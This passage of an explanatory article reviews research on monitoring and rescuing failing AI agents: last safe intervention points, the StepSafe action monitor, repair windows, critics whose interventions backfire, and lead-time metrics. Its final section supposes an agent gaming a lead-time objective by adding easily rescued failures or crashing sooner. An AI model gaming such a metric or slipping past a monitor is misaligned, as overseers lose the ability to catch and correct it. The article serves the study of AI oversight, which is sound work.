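On live websites, the first assumption holds only approximately. Reloading a page may bring back an option that had disappeared, which can make a lost task solvable again, so the evaluator needs a tolerance for the probability of failure. If the task was impossible from the start, the formula gives action 1 as the fatal one, even though no better action existed.

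The researchers use the idea to train small web agents. A larger model, GPT-5.5, reads a failed episode, names the first mistaken step and rewrites the agent's responses from there on. To check its choices, two people independently marked the point of failure in 200 failed episodes without seeing the model's answers. The results depend on what counts as the point of failure:

| Point of failure | Model too early | Exact | Too late |
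|---|---|---|---|
| Too few steps remain to finish the task | 93% | 7% | 0% |
| The agent enters a loop it never leaves | about two thirds | about a quarter | about 10% |

Placing the last safe point too early does little harm to training, because the model only rewrites some steps from which the agent could still have succeeded. Placing it too late would leave the fatal action in the training data.

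But the test does not show that a language model can find the last safe intervention point. The prompt asked for the earliest step that set the agent on the path to failure, which may come long before the task becomes unsolvable. A program that always chose the first step would never be late either. In the 15 failed episodes the researchers used for training, the model's chosen step came after only about 2 of 29 steps on average. When GPT-5.5 took over at those steps, it completed 14 of the 15 tasks. Finding out how much longer GPT-5.5 could have waited would require takeovers at later steps.

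### The decisive error

In *Who Broke the System?*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) investigate which agent's mistake made a team of language-model agents fail. They define the decisive failure step as the earliest step at which correcting a single action would turn the failure into a success. Since only one action changes, the original agents presumably choose all the later ones, which corresponds to an intervention policy that acts once and then returns control to the tested policy. The decisive failure step is the earliest step at which such a correction works, whereas the last safe intervention point is the latest step at which a takeover works.

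Suppose an agent has 20 actions to book a hotel room for 3 May. At action 2, it writes "5 May" in its notes by mistake. It then searches for that date, and at action 9 it spends the user's whole budget on a non-refundable room for the wrong night.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct only action 2 | The agent books the right night |
| Replace only action 9 with a return to the date field | The agent reads its notes, enters 5 May again and pays |
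| A competent agent takes over just before action 9 | It changes the date and books the right night |

The decisive error is action 2, and the first fatal step is action 9. With the best possible intervention policy, the last safe intervention point is step 8, the state after eight actions. As with the car that misclassified an obstacle as a shadow, the mistake to fix comes well before the last chance to intervene. If the evaluator also counts the wasted payment as harm, refusing action 9 prevents the harm but leaves the user without a room.

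If each action has only one outcome and the budget stays the same, the decisive error cannot come after the first fatal step, because if correcting an error leads to success, the task was still solvable when the agent made it. Some failures have no decisive error. If the agent also noted the wrong city, correcting either mistake would leave the other, so no single correction would save the task.

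Xia and colleagues look for the decisive error by having one language model propose which agent made it and at which step. Other models review the proposal and vote, with more confident answers counting more, and the first model then learns from their reviews. The researchers report better accuracy than earlier methods on two benchmarks. However, the models only reason about whether correcting the error would have worked and never carry out the correction. Xia and colleagues point out that replaying episodes can give unstable answers, because changing one action alters later messages and tool results. Repeated rollouts from the same step would measure this instability, which reasoning about a single recorded episode cannot do.

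### StepSafe: stopping before the harm

*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) addresses safety-critical events by training a monitor that reads each proposed action before the agent carries it out. The monitor can let the action proceed, pause to ask for clarification or stop it.

For each harmful training episode, a language model marked three steps. The signal is the first step at which the risk is visible, the boundary is the action that breaks the rules, and the last preventable step is the latest one at which an intervention still prevents the harm. Suppose an agent is preparing a report for an outside company. It reads a message asking for customers' home addresses at step 4 (the signal), copies the addresses into the report against the rules at step 6 (the boundary), and sends the report at step 7 (the last preventable step).

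The monitor's reward depends on where the proposed action falls:

| Proposed action | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the signal, or in a safe episode | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| From the signal until just before the boundary | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| At the boundary, if the harm can still be prevented later | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Between the boundary and the last preventable step | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
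| At the last preventable step | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Stopping at the last preventable step still earns the full reward, because the monitor acts before the agent does. The training method compares each answer only with other answers from the same point in the episode, so a later mistake does not lower the reward for an earlier correct decision.

The monitor also learns from its false alarms by writing rules that describe when an apparent violation is harmless. The program keeps a rule only if it clears at least half of the sampled false alarms and none of the similar real violations.

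Gu and colleagues tested two sizes of StepSafe on five benchmarks with 4,033 episodes in total. StepGuard had the best balance of the earlier open monitors they tested.

| Monitor | Harmful episodes without a timely intervention | Safe episodes left alone |
|---|---|---|
| StepSafe, 8 billion parameters | 21.7% | 74.8% |
| StepSafe, 4 billion parameters | 27.6% | 80.0% |
| StepGuard | 32.7% | 78.5% |
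| AgentDoG | 8.2% | 41.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 82.5% |

AgentDoG misses few harmful episodes, but it also interrupts most of the safe ones.

The balance also depends on how common harm is. If 10 of 1,000 episodes were harmful, the larger StepSafe would intervene in time in about 8 of them and interrupt about 250 of the 990 safe ones. These interruptions are easier to accept if a person can quickly approve a paused action.

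Gu and colleagues examined timing in 1,260 harmful episodes with at least one action before the harm. The larger StepSafe first intervened exactly at the last preventable step in 29.3% of them and came too late or never intervened in 10.9%. In the remaining 60% or so, it intervened earlier. Some of these early interventions may have been false alarms that happened to precede harm. For the smaller version, training on violations and false alarms reduced the share of interventions two or more steps early from 22.8% to 19.5%, while misses rose from 20.2% to 21.3%.

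All these tests used recorded episodes that ended when the monitor intervened, so they do not show whether a real agent would find another way to do the same harm after a refusal. The timing results also depend on annotators having marked the last preventable step correctly. As support, Gu and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.982 between a score that counts every intervention and one that counts only timely interventions. This is weak evidence, because both scores include the same results for safe episodes. If the annotators had wrongly placed every harm at the end of its episode, every intervention would count as timely and the two scores would be identical.

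### SecondChance: how long an error stays repairable

Some effects of an agent's mistake can be undone later, and *SecondChance* examines when this stops being possible. To find exactly when a repair window closes, the researchers must carry out a repair from the state just before an action and prove that no repair exists from the state just after it. They prove this from the environment's code, for example by showing that no available tool can restore a changed value.

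They applied this test to 30 episodes from BFCL, a benchmark in which agents call tools to carry out a series of user requests. In nine episodes, they found an exact closing point, and it was always the mistaken action itself. In another 14, the error could still be repaired at the end. The remaining seven fell into neither group.

For the nine errors, a monitor that checks an action only after its effect is too late, so the check has to come before the action, as in StepSafe. For the 14, detection afterwards would have been early enough. These results do not show that repair windows usually close immediately. The sample is small, and it may over-represent immediate closings because an exact closing point requires a proof, which may be easiest to find when a tool has no undo function.

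The main experiment tested whether agents can make the repairs. It started from 129 saved states, each following a mistake that a language model made by itself during a task. Before testing any agent, the researchers found a working repair for 57 of the errors and proved that 15 were impossible to repair. They didn't know whether the other 57 could be repaired. Twelve models then continued from these states with varying amounts of help, some of them in only two of the three environments. In effect, these were branching rollouts with different intervention policies. Complete recovery means the model both repaired the error and finished the task properly.

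| Help given | All models: error repaired | All models: complete recovery | GPT-6.1-sol: error repaired | GPT-6.1-sol: complete recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% | 21% | 16% |
| Notice that an earlier action was wrong | 2% | 2% | 21% | 15% |
| Location of the mistaken action | 2% | 2% | 27% | 16% |
| Description of the error and repair guidance | 11% | 5% | 43% | 27% |

So an alarm alone is rarely enough, even when it points to the right action. Of the 57 errors that had a working repair, 12 were never repaired by any tested model, even though the point of no return had not passed. The models did repair four of the errors in the unknown group, so an evaluator should not count such cases as lost.

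An agent can complete its task and still leave harm unrepaired. In AppWorld, a set of simulated personal apps, 40 of the 84 runs that completed the task left the original error in place, in some cases a duplicate payment. An evaluator who checked only for task failure would count all 40 as successful rescues.

Repairs can also be temporary. With repair guidance, agents in BFCL corrected the error in 84 runs but later undid the correction in 13 of them. A check immediately after the repair would miss these reversals.

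### How an accurate critic made an agent worse

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested whether predicting task failure helps prevent it. Their critic, a small language model, reads an agent's steps and estimates the probability that the task will fail. It distinguishes failing runs from successful ones well, with an AUROC of 0.94.

When the estimate exceeds 60%, the program either undoes the last action and lets the agent retry, or leaves the action in place and warns the agent that it may fail. Each agent has 15 steps, and the program can intervene up to three times.

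The table shows success rates on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. In the last column, the program intervened only in runs that would otherwise have failed, as it would with a perfect critic.

| Agent | No intervention | Undo and retry | Warning | Undo and retry with a perfect critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0% | 34.7% | 68.0% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 53.3% | 51.3% | 64.7% |
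| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 67.3% | 75.0% |

Undoing actions lowered MiniMax's success by 26 percentage points, while GLM's stayed the same. Whether an intervention helps depends on how many failures it rescues and how many successes it disrupts:

change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

The intervention helps only if p is greater than d/(r + d), where p is the share of tasks that fail without intervention, r is the share of those failures that the intervention rescues, and d is the share of successes that it turns into failures.

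In one run of 100 questions, Qwen failed on 42 without intervention. The interventions rescued 7 of these but turned 11 of the 58 successes into failures. That gives r = 17% and d = 19%, so intervening would help only if more than 53% of the tasks failed. In ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, Qwen failed 94% of the time, and warnings raised its success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

MiniMax failed on 36 of every 100 questions, and undoing actions rescued only 4 of those failures, even with perfect predictions. The number rescued depends on the intervention and on how the agent responds to it.

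Early interventions caused most of the harm because they interrupted agents that already had the right answer. In HotPotQA, every success that turned into a failure was on a question the agent would otherwise have answered at step 0 or 1. In one case, an agent immediately had the correct answer to a question about which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. After an intervention at step 0, it searched instead of answering. The search triggered more interventions, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. The share of questions MiniMax left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

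Vasudev and colleagues recommend not intervening before step 2, but waiting longer is not necessarily better. When they allowed interventions only after step 5, Qwen's success rate on HotPotQA was 53%, compared with 57% without interventions. The four-point difference could be chance, but if it is real, early interventions did not cause all the harm. In ALFWorld, the same rule reduced the success rate with undoing from 7.9% to 4.3%, below the 5.8% without interventions. Late interventions may have come too late to rescue the task, but the experiment did not locate the last safe intervention points.

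An alternative is to let the agent finish the task twice and choose the better result. If the choice were always right, this would raise success on HotPotQA by 7 to 11 percentage points. This works for answering questions, but not for tasks like booking a hotel, where the agent would pay for both bookings.

All the failures in these experiments are task failures. A refusal that ended the run would have r = 0, so by the formula it could never raise the success rate. Refusing makes sense only if the evaluator counts prevented harm separately from unfinished tasks.

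## What does the measure say about an agent's controllability?

Lead time is the time between the last moment when an intervention could have prevented a failure and the failure itself. As the braking example showed, it depends on the agent, the intervention policy and the environment together. Anyone who cites a lead time as evidence that an agent is "controllable" therefore has to say what takes over and under which conditions. "Controllable" also has established meanings in other fields, and the same car can be controllable under one definition but not another.

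### Controllability in control theory

In control theory, a system is controllable if suitable inputs can steer it from any state to any other in finite time. In a linear system, the state x changes at the rate Ax + Bu, where u is the input and A and B are fixed matrices. The standard test is whether the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n, the number of state variables.

A car on a straight road has two state variables, position and speed, and its input is acceleration. B is (0, 1) and AB is (1, 0), so the matrix [B AB] has rank 2 and the car is controllable. It passes this test even when it is 1 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, because the test includes neither acceleration limits nor obstacles. A car with brakes but no accelerator is not controllable in this sense, because it can never speed up, but braking can prevent the collision up to step 17.

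*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines a "controllability value" that is closer to lead time. It applies to shields, which are programs that replace an agent's unsafe actions, when there is a delay. A state's controllability value is the longest delay under which the system can still stay safe from that state. Unlike lead time, this value is better when it is higher. It also exists for states in successful episodes, whereas lead time exists only after a failure. Finding the value takes a lot of computation because the number of states to consider grows exponentially with the delay.

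Research on language and image models gives "controllability" yet another meaning. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification* (2026) uses it to mean whether editing a model's internal representations changes its behaviour.

### Controllability in road safety

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles. According to CCAM Taxonomy's *Controllability* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, the standard defines controllability as the ability of the driver, passengers or others near the vehicle to avoid a specified harm by reacting in time, possibly with outside help. Engineers rate each hazardous situation from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). They combine this rating with the severity of the harm and how often the situation arises to decide how strict the safety requirements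 must be.

This rating is similar to takeover risk with people as the intervention policy, but it applies to a type of situation, not to a step in a recorded episode. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) is also narrower in scope, since it covers hazards caused by malfunctions and excludes a system's nominal performance. If a learned policy crashes the vehicle while all the hardware and software work as designed, a companion standard, ISO 21448, covers the crash.

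A driverless vehicle has no driver to react. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose replacing the driver's reaction with two properties. "Transferability" is the vehicle's ability to hand control to a fallback safely and in time. "Predictability" is how well other road users can anticipate what the vehicle will do. Each has four classes, from 0 (best) to 3 (worst), and an example rule combines them:

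combined class = min(3, T + penalty)

T is the transferability class. The penalty is 0 for predictability classes 0 and 1, 1 for class 2, and 2 for class 3. For example, a lorry with a reliable but limited fallback (transferability class 1) whose movements some road users cannot anticipate (predictability class 2) would be in combined class 2. Shinde and colleagues present the rule as an illustration, and the class thresholds still need calibration. They intend the result to supplement the standard's own controllability rating, not replace it.

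Their timing requirement can be much stricter than the last safe intervention point. The vehicle must reach a safe state within the "fault-tolerant time interval", the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. If the car in the braking example has a sensor fault from the start and the hazardous event is the impact, the interval is 3.0 s. The car takes 2.5 s to stop, so it would have to start braking by 0.5 s, or step 5. Braking at step 17 also prevents the collision, but the car doesn't stop until 4.2 s.

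Transferability also depends on where the vehicle ends up. Stopping on the hard shoulder gets a better class than stopping in the lane. Lead time reflects this difference only if the evaluator's definition of the event includes, for instance, being hit from behind after stopping.

### Safety margins: how many random actions can an agent absorb?

Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much depends on the agent's next few actions. They define the "true criticality" of step t as the expected loss of reward if n random actions replace the agent's own:

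c(t, n) = E[R if π acts throughout] − E[R if n random actions come first, then π]

R is the total discounted reward from step t on. The safety margin is the largest number of random actions that keeps the expected loss within a tolerance ζ:

s(t, ζ) = max { n : c(t, m) ≤ ζ for every m from 0 to n }

In *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Grushin, Woods and colleagues estimate c with branching rollouts. From a saved state, the program takes n random actions, lets the agent resume and compares the reward over the next 459 steps with that of the original episode. It repeats this at least ten times and stops once the estimated sampling error is at most 0.2 with 95% confidence. They use random actions rather than the ones the agent rates worst because the agent's ratings may be wrong.

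These rollouts are too slow for a running system, so the researchers also compute a quick proxy from the agent's neural network. The proxy is the difference between the network's highest and lowest action ratings. For each agent, they took one state from each of 1,000 episodes and measured the losses from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random actions. They used these data to build a table that converts a proxy value and a tolerance into a margin, the largest number of random actions for which the loss should stay within the tolerance in about 95% of cases.

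They tested the margins on two agents that play *Beamrider*, an Atari game in which the player pilots a ship and shoots at enemies. A3C and APE-X are the algorithms that trained the agents. The table shows the average margin in 100 episodes per agent, with a tolerance of 1:

| Agent | Whole episode | 4 steps before the ship's destruction | 2 steps before | 1 step before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | 9.20 | 3.42 | 4.00 | 2.48 |
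| APE-X | 4.72 | 4.50 | 2.50 | 2.00 |

Margins were clearly lower just before the ship's destruction, but for APE-X the margin four steps before was still close to the average. The proxy, which is higher when the margin is lower, was among the highest 5% of all its values just before the loss in 47% of cases for A3C and 22% for APE-X. A signal unrelated to losses would be in its top 5% in about 5% of cases, so the proxy is informative about losses for both agents.

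Grushin and colleagues suggest that supervising only 5% of decisions could prevent almost half of the A3C agent's losses. But nobody took over in the experiment, and the figure describes the moment just before the loss. If the ship had to start dodging five steps earlier, an alarm at that moment would come too late. The calibration data also excluded the last 32 steps of every episode, so the 95% confidence level may not hold near the end of a game.

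### Why a small margin doesn't mean a difficult rescue

Safety margins measure how well an agent tolerates bad actions, while takeover risk depends on what a good intervention policy can do. Suppose a car is crossing a narrow bridge, and three random steering actions in a row would usually send it through the railing, so its margin may be only two steps. If the intervention policy steers straight and brakes, a takeover still works at every point on the bridge.

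The margin can also be unlimited after the point of no return. In the braking example, the tested policy never brakes and always crashes. If a crash deducts 1 point no matter when it happens, random actions cannot make the result worse, so true criticality is never above zero and the margin is unlimited throughout the episode.

Grushin and colleagues acknowledge that true criticality is low when the agent's own actions cause the loss. They argue that the proxy can still be high, because the network has learned from similar situations in which the choice of action mattered. This may explain the *Beamrider* result, but the proxy would not help if an agent had never learned that obstacles are dangerous.

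Other definitions of criticality have a similar limitation. *Drowning in Routine* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, calls a state "routine" if every action the policy might choose leads to the same distribution of returns. A policy that never brakes might choose only one action at step 17, so that state counts as routine even though it is the last chance to prevent the crash.

*CARL* (2025) uses the entropy of the policy's action probabilities, which is higher when the probability is spread more evenly across actions. *DiVeR* (2026) samples several actions from a robot policy and measures how much their internal representations differ. It reports that this score correlates with a rollout-based measure of criticality. But both scores would be zero for a policy that assigns all its probability to driving on.

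These proxies can rank the same states in opposite orders. If an agent chooses between two actions with probability 0.5 each, it has no preference, so its entropy is at its maximum and the gap in log-probability that Grushin and colleagues use for A3C is zero. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, the agent strongly prefers one action, so the entropy is close to zero and the gap is 4.6. An evaluator still needs to test takeovers from the states that either proxy identifies to find out whether a rescue would work.

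### Comparing two agents

An agent that fails more often can be the safer choice if a monitor watches it and its lead time is short, because a short lead time leaves more time for a takeover.

Suppose agent A has 10 events per 1,000 episodes, each with a lead time of 2 steps, and agent B has 2 events per 1,000 episodes, each with a lead time of 40 steps. Suppose also that the monitor detects every coming failure and raises no false alarms, that the handover takes 10 steps, and that a takeover always succeeds if it happens at or before the last safe point.

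| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Events without a monitor | 10 | 2 |
| Lead time | 2 steps | 40 steps |
| Warning needed, including handover | 12 steps | 50 steps |
| Events left with 5 steps of warning | 10 | 2 |
| Events left with 20 steps of warning | 0 | 2 |
| Events left with 60 steps of warning | 0 | 0 |

Agent B is safer than agent A when neither has a monitor. A is safer with a monitor that gives 20 steps of warning, and the two are equally safe with 60 steps.

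A's advantage depends on the monitor's reliability. If the monitor misses a quarter of A's failures, A has 2.5 events per 1,000 episodes on average, which is more than B's 2. With 20 steps of warning, A is safer only if the monitor misses fewer than 20% of its failures. The evaluator also needs more data to be confident about B. Two events in 1,000 episodes are compatible with a true rate from about 0.2 to 7 per 1,000, and the estimate of B's lead time comes from only two episodes.

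### Reporting the results

An average lead time cannot support this kind of comparison, because it leaves out how often the agent fails. A useful report gives the event rate, the share of events without a safe point, and a curve that shows how many events a takeover could still prevent k steps beforehand:

P(k) = number of events per 1,000 episodes with q(t_e − k) ≤ δ

Suppose an agent has 20 events in 1,000 episodes. Five have no safe point. The lead time is 3 steps in six events, 12 steps in five and 30 steps in four. If every earlier takeover works too, the curve has these values:

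| Takeover before the event | Preventable events | Remaining events |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0 | 20 |
| 3 steps | 6 | 14 |
| 12 steps | 11 | 9 |
| 30 steps | 15 | 5 |

If a monitor raises its alarm 20 steps before each event and the handover takes 10 steps, the intervention policy takes control 10 steps before the event and can prevent 6 of the 20 events. The 15 preventable events have an average lead time of 13.2 steps, but a takeover 14 steps beforehand would prevent only 11 of them.

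"Preventable" here means that the takeover risk is within the tolerance, so some of these takeovers may still fail. If a takeover can fail at one step and work at a later one, as with the walking robot, the curve can fall as k increases. The evaluator should then plot the curve for every k instead of calculating it from the lead times.

The evaluator should also report the conditions under which the curve was measured. For driverless vehicles, Shinde and colleagues propose reporting the operating conditions, the type of fault, the time limit, the definition of failure, the sample size and a lower confidence bound on the fallback's success rate.

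They also propose comparing the transferability class claimed for the design with the class that tests support under particular conditions. Designers may assume, for instance, that a lorry can always stop on the hard shoulder, but on some roads the shoulder is blocked. If the tested class is one level worse than the claimed one, the developer has to qualify the claim, test further or restrict where the lorry drives. If it is two or more levels worse, the claim is invalid for those conditions.

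The choice of intervention policy can change which agent looks easier to rescue. Suppose agent C hits obstacles at 20 m/s on an open road, and agent D hits them at 13 m/s in a street too narrow for swerving. If the intervention policy can only brake, at 8 m/s², the lead time is 13 steps for C and 9 for D. If it can also swerve at 8 m/s², C's lead time falls to 8 steps, while D's stays at 9.

A small change in tolerance can matter just as much, as in the example with the occasionally wet road. A report should therefore show the curve for several tolerances and for each intervention policy developers might realistically use. Two agents are comparable only if the evaluator used the same event definition and horizon for both.

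### What failed episodes leave out

Lead times come only from failures, so they can misrepresent an agent's progress. Suppose an agent has ten failures, eight with a lead time of 2 steps and two with a lead time of 40. The average is 9.6 steps. If retraining eliminates the eight failures with short lead times, the average rises to 40 steps, even though the agent is safer and has no new failures.

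Failure records from supervised systems have a similar bias, because they include only the crashes that the safety driver could not or did not prevent. These probably have longer lead times than the crashes the driver prevented. To study the prevented crashes, the evaluator has to reconstruct what would have happened without the takeover.

Successful episodes can also contain states from which the fallback would fail, such as those just before the late swerve in the braking example. An evaluator can detect such states by testing takeovers from states sampled across all episodes. The share of time during which a takeover would fail shows how often the system depends entirely on the tested policy.

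Some dangers may not appear in any recorded episode. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated car whose learned controller showed no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 runs. The rate of unsafe behaviour could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. Their program, ReachECO, computes a set containing every state the car could reach, and it found a possible violation after three steps.

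ReachECO then searches for actions that would keep the car safe. If there are none at the step before the violation, it goes back another step and searches again. This is much like a backward scan, but for a whole group of states at once. In this case, it changed the controller's action in 39 small regions of the state space and could then prove the controller safe.

The sampled runs had almost never entered several of these regions. The danger may have been real but rare, or it may have been an artefact, because the computed set can include states that the car could never reach. In either case, an evaluator who studied only failed episodes would have had no lead times to measure.

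### What would training on lead time reward?

Training an agent to shorten its lead times could make it more dangerous, though developers might be tempted to do so because short lead times make rescues easier. If an agent has two failures with lead times of 40 steps each, adding 38 failures with lead times of 2 steps each lowers the average to 3.9 steps. This improves the agent's score even though it now fails 20 times as often.

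An agent could also shorten its lead time by crashing sooner. If the car in the braking example accelerates at 4 m/s² from step 17 on, it crashes at step 29 and the lead time falls from 13 to 12 steps. The last safe point is still step 17, but the car now hits the obstacle at almost 25 m/s instead of 20.

If the average excludes failures that have no safe point, an agent can also improve its score by making a failure unavoidable from the start. Rewarding long lead times would be no better, because the agent would benefit from losing its last chance of rescue as early as possible.

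A better training target is how often the agent needs a takeover at all. Wagener and colleagues prove a bound that supports this approach. In simplified form, for the same agent with and without takeovers, it is

Pr(violation without takeovers) ≤ Pr(violation with takeovers) + Pr(agent triggers a takeover)

If the agent triggers a takeover in 1% of episodes, and violations occur in 0.1% of episodes run with takeovers enabled, the agent alone has violations in at most 1.1% of episodes. Training that reduces either rate lowers this limit. An agent cannot improve its score by adding failures that are easy to rescue, because each one adds a takeover.

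Developers can also encourage an agent to keep more time in reserve. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) describes a shield that receives observations late and so cannot determine the current state exactly. When it has to correct an action, it can choose the one with the highest average controllability value over all the states the system might be in. This favours states that stay safe even with long delays. The paper's driving tests used a different measure, robustness, so they do not show how well this choice works in traffic. Controllability would also be a poor sole objective, because a car can tolerate very long delays by staying parked.
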